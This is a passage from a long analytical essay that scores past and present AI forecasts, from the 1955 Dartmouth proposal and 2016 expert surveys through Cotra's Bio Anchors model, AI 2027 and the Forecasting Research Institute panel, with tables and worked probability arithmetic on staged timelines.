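AI's founders had made the same mistake in 1955. In their proposal for the Dartmouth conference, they suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer in getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this confidence came partly from human intuitions about difficulty. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so there seemed little reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be much harder.

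How hard tasks are for people is a fair guide to the order in which AI will master them within a single field, but not across unrelated fields, as Moravec's paradox would have suggested. The Dartmouth group underestimated how hard language would be, and the 2016 researchers underestimated how much longer robots would take than software.

### Listing the bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne used a more careful method, ranking jobs by how much they required abilities that machines lacked. Brooks similarly listed in 2014 what an AI would need to be dangerous on purpose.

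Armstrong and colleagues would expect breaking the problem into parts to work better than intuition, because experts tend to do better that way. It did help. Both lists included skill with physical objects, which still limits what robots can do.

But a list of obstacles does not show the order in which engineers will overcome them. Nothing in Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks suggested that training on large amounts of text would improve conversation, writing and programming at the same time. Brooks treated his obstacles as separate engineering projects, so he had no reason to expect one method to make progress on several of them.

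Frey and Osborne made their best prediction about software by considering how much code programs could learn from. If they had ranked every job by how much usable data its workers produce, they would probably have put programming and writing well ahead of roofing.

### Comparing AI with earlier machines

In 2015 Ng compared the coming job losses to the move from farms to factories, though he expected them to happen much faster. When machines took over farm work, people moved into jobs that needed more thought. If AI followed the same path, it would take simple work first and leave people time to move into harder work. The White House's 2016 report also fit this pattern, predicting the greatest harm to lower-wage jobs.

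History was a good guide to how employers and customers would respond to AI. Employers adopted it slowly, as they had adopted computers, and customers sometimes wanted more of the work when it became cheaper. History was a worse guide to which jobs AI would affect, partly because forecasters could choose between very different precedents. Tractors replaced physical work, but office computers mainly replaced clerical work and left cleaners and cooks with much the same jobs. A forecaster who treated AI as a better office computer would have predicted the order of events more accurately.

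Past machines had done one job or a few related ones, so it was natural to expect narrow AI to take over occupations one at a time. Neither precedent gave a reason to expect a single machine that could draft a contract, write a program and explain a medical scan.

### Waiting for an unknown breakthrough

Ng's other argument was that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Almost a third of the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey also thought that a completely unknown method might contribute. People who reason this way can sensibly refuse to give a date, but many gave one anyway, and "hundreds of years" is a claim that human-level AI is far off.

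Whether Ng was right depends on what counts as a different idea. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and few people in 2015 would have guessed how well it would work. Yet a transformer is still a neural network that learns from data, and the companies that built on it got much of their improvement from more computing power. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that AI has needed no new paradigm since 2020. The closest thing to a new paradigm came around 2024, when companies began giving models more computing time to work on each answer.

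Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why insight is so hard to predict. They wrote that if building true AI was as hard as proving the hypothesis, then dates for AI were much less reliable. Twelve years later, an AI built largely through grind helped prove the hypothesis. Forecasters who had put both problems in the "insight" category had no reason to expect that work on one would solve the other.

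Extrapolating from past disappointments can also be a mistake. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and how much trouble computers would have with ambiguous language. But he suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone comparing credentials in the 1960s would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth experts over Dreyfus.

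### Averaging the experts

Averaging many forecasts reduces their random errors but not the errors they share. Suppose every forecast date is wrong by the same amount, plus its own random error, typically 26 years. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces the typical random error to 26 ÷ √100, or 2.6 years, but leaves the shared error unchanged.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have shared an error about mathematics. They were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach by 2023, but shuffling their predicted dates among the milestones gave only weak evidence that they knew which ones. Adding more respondents from the same conferences would probably not have helped. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the panel of 352 experts as impressive, but much less so in light of the 2022 follow-up survey.

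The kind of average also matters. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because people could enter any year up to 5000 and a few chose very late ones. The choice of experts matters at least as much. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop, 100 of the 123 people who answered thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, a small group at a conference on general AI expected machines to do Nobel-quality research by 2045.

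### Do forecasters' records help to choose between them?

People who predict when human-level AI will arrive have hardly any track record to judge them by. Armstrong and colleagues studied 95 predictions of its arrival date, made from 1950 to 2012, which researchers at MIRI had collected from the internet. Experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. Leaving out predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the year they were made.

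These figures cannot show who was closest, because most of the predicted dates had not passed and nobody knew the right answer. They mainly show that the experts could not all be right. Armstrong and colleagues think expert judgement tends to be poor in AI forecasting, because people get little feedback and the problem never repeats.

Wider studies of futurists have more predictions to score. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes how the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by three science-fiction writers, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and Karnofsky looked at predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead. His table also includes Kurzweil and a well-known 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and leaves out predictions that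 graders found ambiguous.

| Forecaster | What the graders scored | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 52 long-range predictions | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 277 long-range predictions | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 60 long-range predictions | 32% |
| Kurzweil | Predictions from 1999 about 2009 | 48% |
| Kurzweil | Predictions from 1999 about 2019 | About a quarter |
| Kahn and Wiener | 100 technology forecasts for 2000 | About 45% |

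Karnofsky calls the three writers' combined record mediocre but far from hopeless. But nobody knows what a good score would be, because that depends on how surprising the predictions were when the writers made them. Arb asked graders to rate how surprising they were, but the graders already knew what had happened. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb usually assumed an average one for the author.

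The graders and their methods also varied. For the Kahn and Wiener book, eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale, according to Open Philanthropy. For Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers and counted any that had come true by 2011 as correct. Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 in reviews he commissioned. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which discusses the volunteers' results, calls him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

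The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to him, explains that he took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid just picking people with good reputations. None of the futurists he could score got more than about 10% right, and he gave Kurzweil 7%. He scored a different list of Kurzweil's predictions than the volunteers did and used a stricter standard, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The reply also disagrees with how he judged the records.

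Luu found that the best forecasters knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes. One of his examples was Gates, whose memos with other Microsoft executives in the 1990s predicted well how the internet would develop. Luu chose these successful forecasters from memory, so they may be a biased sample. Still, his explanation fits Gates's answers on Reddit in 2015, which predicted software better than robots.

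### One forecaster's score by method

Miles Brundage made it easier to compare methods by recording his own predictions with probabilities. At the start of 2017 he predicted what AI would achieve that year, and in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. His calculation includes one prediction that he said he was leaving out. Without it, the score is 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time.

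He predicted best when he extended a trend line on a graph. He made three predictions this way, each a range for AI's average score on a set of Atari games, and all three came true. Their Brier scores averaged 0.12, compared with 0.25 for his other eight predictions (lower is better). He did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a research topic was. Whenever he was wrong, he had overestimated progress.

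Three predictions about the same games are not much evidence, and two of them came true partly because researchers used far more computing power than before. The best system that used roughly the earlier amount of computing power reached a median of 223% of a human tester's score, below the 300% that Brundage had set as his minimum.

His results also show that a forecaster can predict a trend well and still get the order of events wrong. He gave AI a 70% chance of clearly beating people at the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a 60% chance of doing so in a set of 3D maze games called Labyrinth. AI succeeded in Labyrinth but failed at Montezuma's Revenge. He had predicted the average score across dozens of Atari games well, but he could not tell from that average which game would be hard.

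### Cotra's model and its one bad number

The most thorough attempt to forecast AI from computing power came in 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model usually called Bio Anchors. It compares the number of calculations needed to train a human-level AI with the number developers could afford each year. Cotra estimated the requirement in several ways, including one based on the human brain and another based on all the calculations in animals' brains over the history of evolution, about 10^45. The model's central estimate for human-level AI was in the early 2050s.

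Alexander's review draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Cotra's numbers, and those in a later version of the model, against data from Epoch AI. Cotra predicted fairly closely how fast companies would increase spending and computing would get cheaper. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with fewer calculations. She expected these to make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3.

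If efficiency improves 1.3 times a year, it rises about 5 times over six years; at 3 times a year, it rises more than 700 times. When Crox put Epoch's figures into the later version of the model, it gave a date of about 2030. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the pace, which agree fairly well at roughly three to four times a year.

Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had researched least. In her main source, the number of calculations needed for one image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. That is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, but she used a lower rate because she expected progress towards general AI to be slower than on a narrow test. Later work found much faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers still had more to improve.

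Alexander finds the result encouraging because correcting one number would have made the forecast very good. This is a generous way to judge the model, because if Cotra had got a date of 2030 in 2020, she might have doubted it and looked for reasons to lower some other number. People who build a model with many uncertain inputs can unintentionally adjust it until it gives an answer they find reasonable. The model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, so it was overconfident as well as late.

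### Did the extrapolators win?

Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Legg's of about 2025 have held up much better than the centuries that Ng and Brooks predicted. This is only weak evidence that people should have listened to Kurzweil and Legg, since two people are a small sample and we remember them partly because their dates now look good. Other forecasters who extrapolated trends did worse. Hanson extrapolated the progress that researchers reported and got centuries. Cotra extrapolated computing power far more carefully than Kurzweil and was probably about 20 years too late.

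Kurzweil's method also failed when he applied it elsewhere. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy each year. The actual annual gain in the United States was about a fifth of a year. Computing power was a much better subject for extrapolation because it had decades of steady data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise says that trends in computing have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, but it calls for independent researchers to test the models built on them.

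Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not rank tasks. Suppose developers can afford *C* calculations today, this grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a task needs *R*. Then

years until AI can do the task = log(*R* ÷ *C*) ÷ log(*g*).

*C* and *g* are the same for every task, so the task with the smallest *R* is always predicted first, however fast computing grows. The predicted order therefore depends entirely on guesses about how much computing each task needs. In 2016 nobody knew whether proving a theorem would take more computing than folding laundry, and for laundry the main obstacle may have been a lack of data.

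The growth rate does affect the time between stages. If one task needs 100 times today's computing and another needs 10,000 times, the second comes 3.6 years after the first at the growth Cotra expected, counting better algorithms as extra computing, and 1.9 years after it at the growth Crox found. So anyone who underestimates the pace of progress will expect the stages to be too far apart, even if they get the order right.

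Combining an extrapolated date with another forecast can also suggest an order of events. In 2015 Gates thought AI might cause serious problems for employment in 20 to 30 years, while Legg expected human-level AI in about ten. If both were right, general AI would come before the worst job losses, the opposite of what Gates predicted. The order doesn't follow from Legg's date alone, because that date isn't an estimate of how quickly employers would replace people.

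## How far can today's staged forecasts be trusted?

In the best-known staged forecast of recent years, AI takes over programming, then AI research, then nearly all mental work, all within a year or two. The order is probably right, partly because the definitions of the stages almost guarantee it. The dates and the gaps between stages deserve much less trust. Forecasters have predicted AI test scores a year ahead fairly well, but those who expect human-level AI soon have done no better at this than those who expect it late.

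### From automated coder to superintelligence

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could have taken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write the forecast's sequel, *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

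*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In later updates, the project defined the stages more exactly:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
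- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is far beyond that level.

Today's staged forecasts have short gaps between stages for the reason Bostrom gave in 2014, that AI that can do AI research would speed up work on the next stage. Since August 2026, the forecast dates have been based on the assumption that companies go as fast as the technology allows. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, nobody will be able to score these forecasts properly.

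### Capable AI first, a changed society much later

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask which parts of a trial could safely be sped up, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

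This view goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that adoption lags invention by decades where mistakes can kill people.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. Most tests of this use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

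They expect capable AI to arrive well before it transforms society, but they give no dates and don't say how many years apart the two would be, so their forecast cannot be scored with a Brier score. Much of it is compatible with *AI 2027*. A lab could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while most hospitals and law firms still work in 2035 much as they do now. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens once such an AI exists, since people who expect superintelligence soon often think it would overcome the delays in adoption.

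### The first grades for *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
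| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |

The forecast for the programming score was clearly too high. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AI had scored 72% when the forecast was made and was expected to gain 13 points within months, but it gained 2.5. The best score at the end of the year was still only 81%.

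The overall figure of 65% depends on how one averages the grades. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, but the authors prefer to average within each subject first, which gives a range of 58% to 66%. They also had trouble grading the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, because their published graph contained an error. Progress was on schedule compared with a typical run of their 2025 model, but a third too slow compared with the graph.

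The forecasters judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. As they had expected, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but few people used them regularly, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. Some of these predictions were easy, and the forecasters say that one long passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when they published it. They also graded their own predictions, though they did so in public and reported the misses.

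By August, the estimate of progress had risen to roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions were counted. They also saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

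All these grades cover the period before the first stage. They measure how fast AI approached automated coding, so they cannot show whether the later stages will follow in order or how quickly.

### One-year forecasts by larger groups

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most respondents found it through the website AI Digest, and they were far more optimistic about the pace of AI than most experts.

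| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
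| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five tests were good, considering that the best FrontierMath score was only 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% while people were still answering. The forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were much worse. The group expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern.

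Some members of the AI Futures Project did very well. The project reported that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. This shows that they follow the field closely and can judge where it will be in a year. But it is weak support for their longer forecasts, because people with later dates for human-level AI scored about as well. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI late if they think the tests capture little of what a real job involves.

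The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that is closer to mainstream opinion. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer new questions every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions.

The panel has often been too cautious about tests. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the experts had still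 expected a score of 33% to take five years.

The same thing happened in the spring of 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that the model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

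Older forecasts erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from its earlier tournament on threats to human survival. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI's progress on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated it most. They had earned that title mainly by predicting geopolitics, where it often helps to start by assuming that little will change.

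So *AI 2027* overestimated progress in programming in 2025, the panel has usually underestimated progress, and the 421 volunteers came closest. This doesn't show that the truth about superintelligence also lies between *AI 2027* and the panel, because a group's forecast of a test score can be a few points off for reasons that have little to do with its views about 2040.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2030

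In 2025 the panel's median expert gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The superforecasters also gave it about a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Neither result has settled the question yet. The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so. Under the institute's rules, a proof must have been out in a suitable publication for at least two years, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Solutions from autumn 2026 therefore cannot count before autumn 2028. The institute has recognised only one solution so far, that of the Poincaré conjecture, and did so seven years after publication.

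Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, had read those rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% forecast will almost certainly have a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI did the mathematics a year before the deadline. He was right about the rules, but a reader who took the 2% as an estimate of AI's ability would have been badly misled.

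The rules also make the panel's 20% hard to interpret. Mayland suspected that the fine print had lowered other people's forecasts, but nobody knows by how much. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. That is probably too late even with the delay for peer review, though it is debatable whether AI solved either problem independently.

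### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Its authors pushed them later during 2025 and pulled them much earlier in 2026.

| When | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: full coding automation, then superintelligence | Both in 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Mid-2028 |
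| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's even chance of a superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors: superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors: top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the change in April, and Eli Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. The August update reported that the authors' dates had hardly changed but that they felt more confident.

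Their preferred method in August shows how much rests on a few guesses. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

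months needed = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which is six weeks shorter and would move the date half a year earlier, to November 2027.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months *ahead* of *AI 2027* on this measure. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

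The authors concluded that their model was wrong, although events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen. They could not say with confidence why it was wrong. They tried several simpler methods, most of which predicted a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A version of the old model that kept only the runs matching METR's estimate gave February 2027. The agreement between these methods counts for less because several of them rely on figures from Anthropic, including its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

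The blogger Karthik Tadepalli disputes those estimates in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He notes that some come from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff clicked an emoji, and that by October the staff put the speed-up at 12 times. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The typical OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of their colleagues to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The total speed-up from AI is probably larger, because that comparison is with an older model, but the result is still hard to reconcile with 12 times.

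Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. A company has good reason to do this when its researchers suddenly get more done.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people changed their minds in November because they had ignored what the companies were already saying. He advises people to have one plan in case the crucial events come in 2027 and another in case they do not.

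Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and these authors explain each change. But their dates have moved by a year or more within a few months, and the whole sequence they predict lasts only a year or two. A plan that depends on the exact year is therefore risky.

### Dates from the expert panel

The institute's panel gives a date about 20 years later than the project's, for a milestone that is in some ways easier.

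| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the cost of a person | Median of 2050, if it comes by 2100 |
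| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it comes by 2100 |

AI that beats the *top* expert in nearly everything needs more ability than AI that beats nine professionals in ten, so on ability alone the panel's milestone should come first. But the panel's milestone also requires a company to sell the system at an affordable price and more than half the panel to agree that it exists. Those conditions might add several years, but they can hardly account for 20.

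The median of 2050 also leaves out the people's doubts about whether it will happen this century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance of general AI before 2100 and, if it came, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from different questions.)

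The panel's dates for test results have often been too late, so its next dates should probably be earlier. That does not make 2027 right, because a five-year error about a programming score is much easier to correct than an error about every office job.

### Order among mental tasks

The researchers surveyed in 2016 ranked tasks well when one was a harder version of another. For example, original mathematics is a harder version of competition mathematics. They did little better than chance when the tasks weren't related in this way.

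The order from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI resembles the easy case, because AI research includes programming and the "virtually all mental tasks" of the last stage include AI research. It would be surprising if AI could replace the researchers but not the programmers. Confidence of 90% or more in this order therefore seems reasonable, and the forecasters will deserve little credit if it turns out to be right.

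The main prediction in today's staged forecasts is that AI will master law, medicine, management and everything else soon after it masters AI research. This requires comparing unrelated fields, which the forecasters of 2016 did badly. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is no evidence for this prediction, because the report covers only AI research. People who expect a long delay usually place it after AI has mastered AI research, when AI needs data from fields that labs know little about. Mowshowitz expects the remaining steps to follow quickly, because companies would use AI that can do research to build better AI.

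Good one-year forecasts do not settle whether AI's abilities will spread quickly from AI research to all other mental work. The tests they predict consist almost entirely of problems with answers that a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much weaker where no such check exists. Some evidence points the other way. In August, Lifland and colleagues mentioned early results in which a Claude model matched human experts at judging which research is worth doing, but those tests also used questions with checkable answers. It seems fair to be little more than 50% confident in a quick spread.

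### Mental work before physical work

Frey and Osborne, Gates and the surveyed researchers all expected machines to do a lot of physical work before they did creative or technical work, and they were wrong. Today's forecasters mostly expect machines to do mental work first. The AI Futures Project's stages don't cover lifting patients, and the institute's panel excludes jobs that are mainly physical from its definition of general AI.

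The claim that AI will do most mental work before robots do most manual work is probably their safest, apart from those that are nearly true by definition. AI already writes software and proves theorems, while robots still struggle with irregular objects, so the claim would be wrong only if that order reversed. Confidence of 80% to 90% in it seems justified.

Forecasters learned from the last ten years to expect robots to lag, but that pattern may not hold. Robots have lagged mainly because data is lacking and hardware improves slowly. If a lab found a way to teach robots from ordinary video, robots could catch up quickly, just as language models surprised people who had studied the machines of 2013. The one-year surveys offer little help here because their questions covered software, revenue and opinion.

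### Ability before adoption

AI has to be able to do a job before employers can use it for that job. A forecast can't get that order wrong, but it can be wrong about how long the delay will be. People who predicted in 2014–2016 that job losses would quickly follow AI's ability to do the work were mostly too early. Hinton, for example, was right that AI would become good at reading scans but wrong that hospitals would soon stop needing more radiologists.

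That record supports Kapoor and colleagues, at least for work with strict rules or high risks. Driverless taxis, for example, provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The panel's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2%, the result of doubling the share every year. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that capabilities build up faster than they are deployed, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

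The panel as a whole also expects ordinary work to change slowly. Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. This forecast is for AI assisting workers, which falls far short of replacing them.

Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms is a good reason to doubt that society will change as quickly as the technology. But customers can adopt AI faster than enthusiasts expect. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review underestimated revenue by half, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. Slow adoption is also not evidence against *AI 2027*, because every stage up to superintelligence could happen inside one company, and an AI lab does not need a regulator's permission to use its own models in research.

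### The time between stages

The predicted length of the gap between two events deserves the least confidence. The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted a gap of roughly 10 to 15 years, depending on how their answers are averaged, between AI matching the best students in a mathematics competition and AI proving important new theorems. The real gap was about one year. For the time between capable machines and widespread job losses, forecasters more often predicted too short a gap. Halving every predicted gap to correct for past mistakes would have improved the forecasts about mathematics but worsened those about radiologists.

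Today's forecasters disagree even when they use the same model. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year from full coding automation to superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. In August they found that their model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI after someone finds a better method. Accounting for that time made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they could have missed other steps. Brendan Halstead allowed for this by giving a 25% chance that something would stretch the gap to at least six months.

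Nobody has tested a forecast of these gaps, because the first stage has not arrived. Even its arrival will be hard to recognize, since the definitions depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, and no company will ever have to choose. OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would give up is probably the closest thing to a measurement, but it relies on people answering an odd question honestly.

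### Three steps at 70% each

A forecaster can be fairly confident of each step in a sequence and still expect the whole sequence to fail. Suppose someone predicts an automated coder by the end of 2027, a superhuman AI researcher within a year after that, and superintelligence within another year. They give the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving on time, and each later step a 70% chance if the steps before it arrive on time. The whole sequence then has about a 34% chance of happening on schedule.

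| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The automated coder is late | 0.3 | 30% |
| The coder is on time, but the AI researcher is late | 0.7 × 0.3 | 21% |
| The coder and the researcher are on time, but superintelligence is late | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 15% |
| Everything is on time | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34% |

A forecaster who is 70% confident in each of three steps should expect to get at least one wrong about two-thirds of the time. To be 70% confident of the whole sequence, they would need to be about 89% confident of each step. With five steps at 70%, the chance of getting them all right falls to 17%.

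Multiplying like this is only correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In AI the steps are related, because whatever makes the first one come early, such as better algorithms, may also help with the next. Someone who expects this might give the three steps 70%, 85% and 90%, which makes 54% overall. Detailed stories can tempt people to give even higher probabilities, since each event seems to lead naturally to the next.

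The 34% is also not the chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2029, because it could still arrive by then if the automated coder were six months late and the later steps were unusually quick. A government that dismissed *AI 2027* because it got one stage wrong could be badly unprepared.

The same arithmetic can be applied in reverse to the November update. Suppose one of its forecasters gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance, which is in the middle of the published range. If the second cannot arrive without the first, that forecaster must think that if the researcher arrives by the deadline, there is a 71% chance (0.5 ÷ 0.7) that AI will also surpass the top experts in virtually everything by then. That leaves a gap of months between the two milestones, and the evidence from Anthropic that prompted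 the update has little bearing on the length of that gap.
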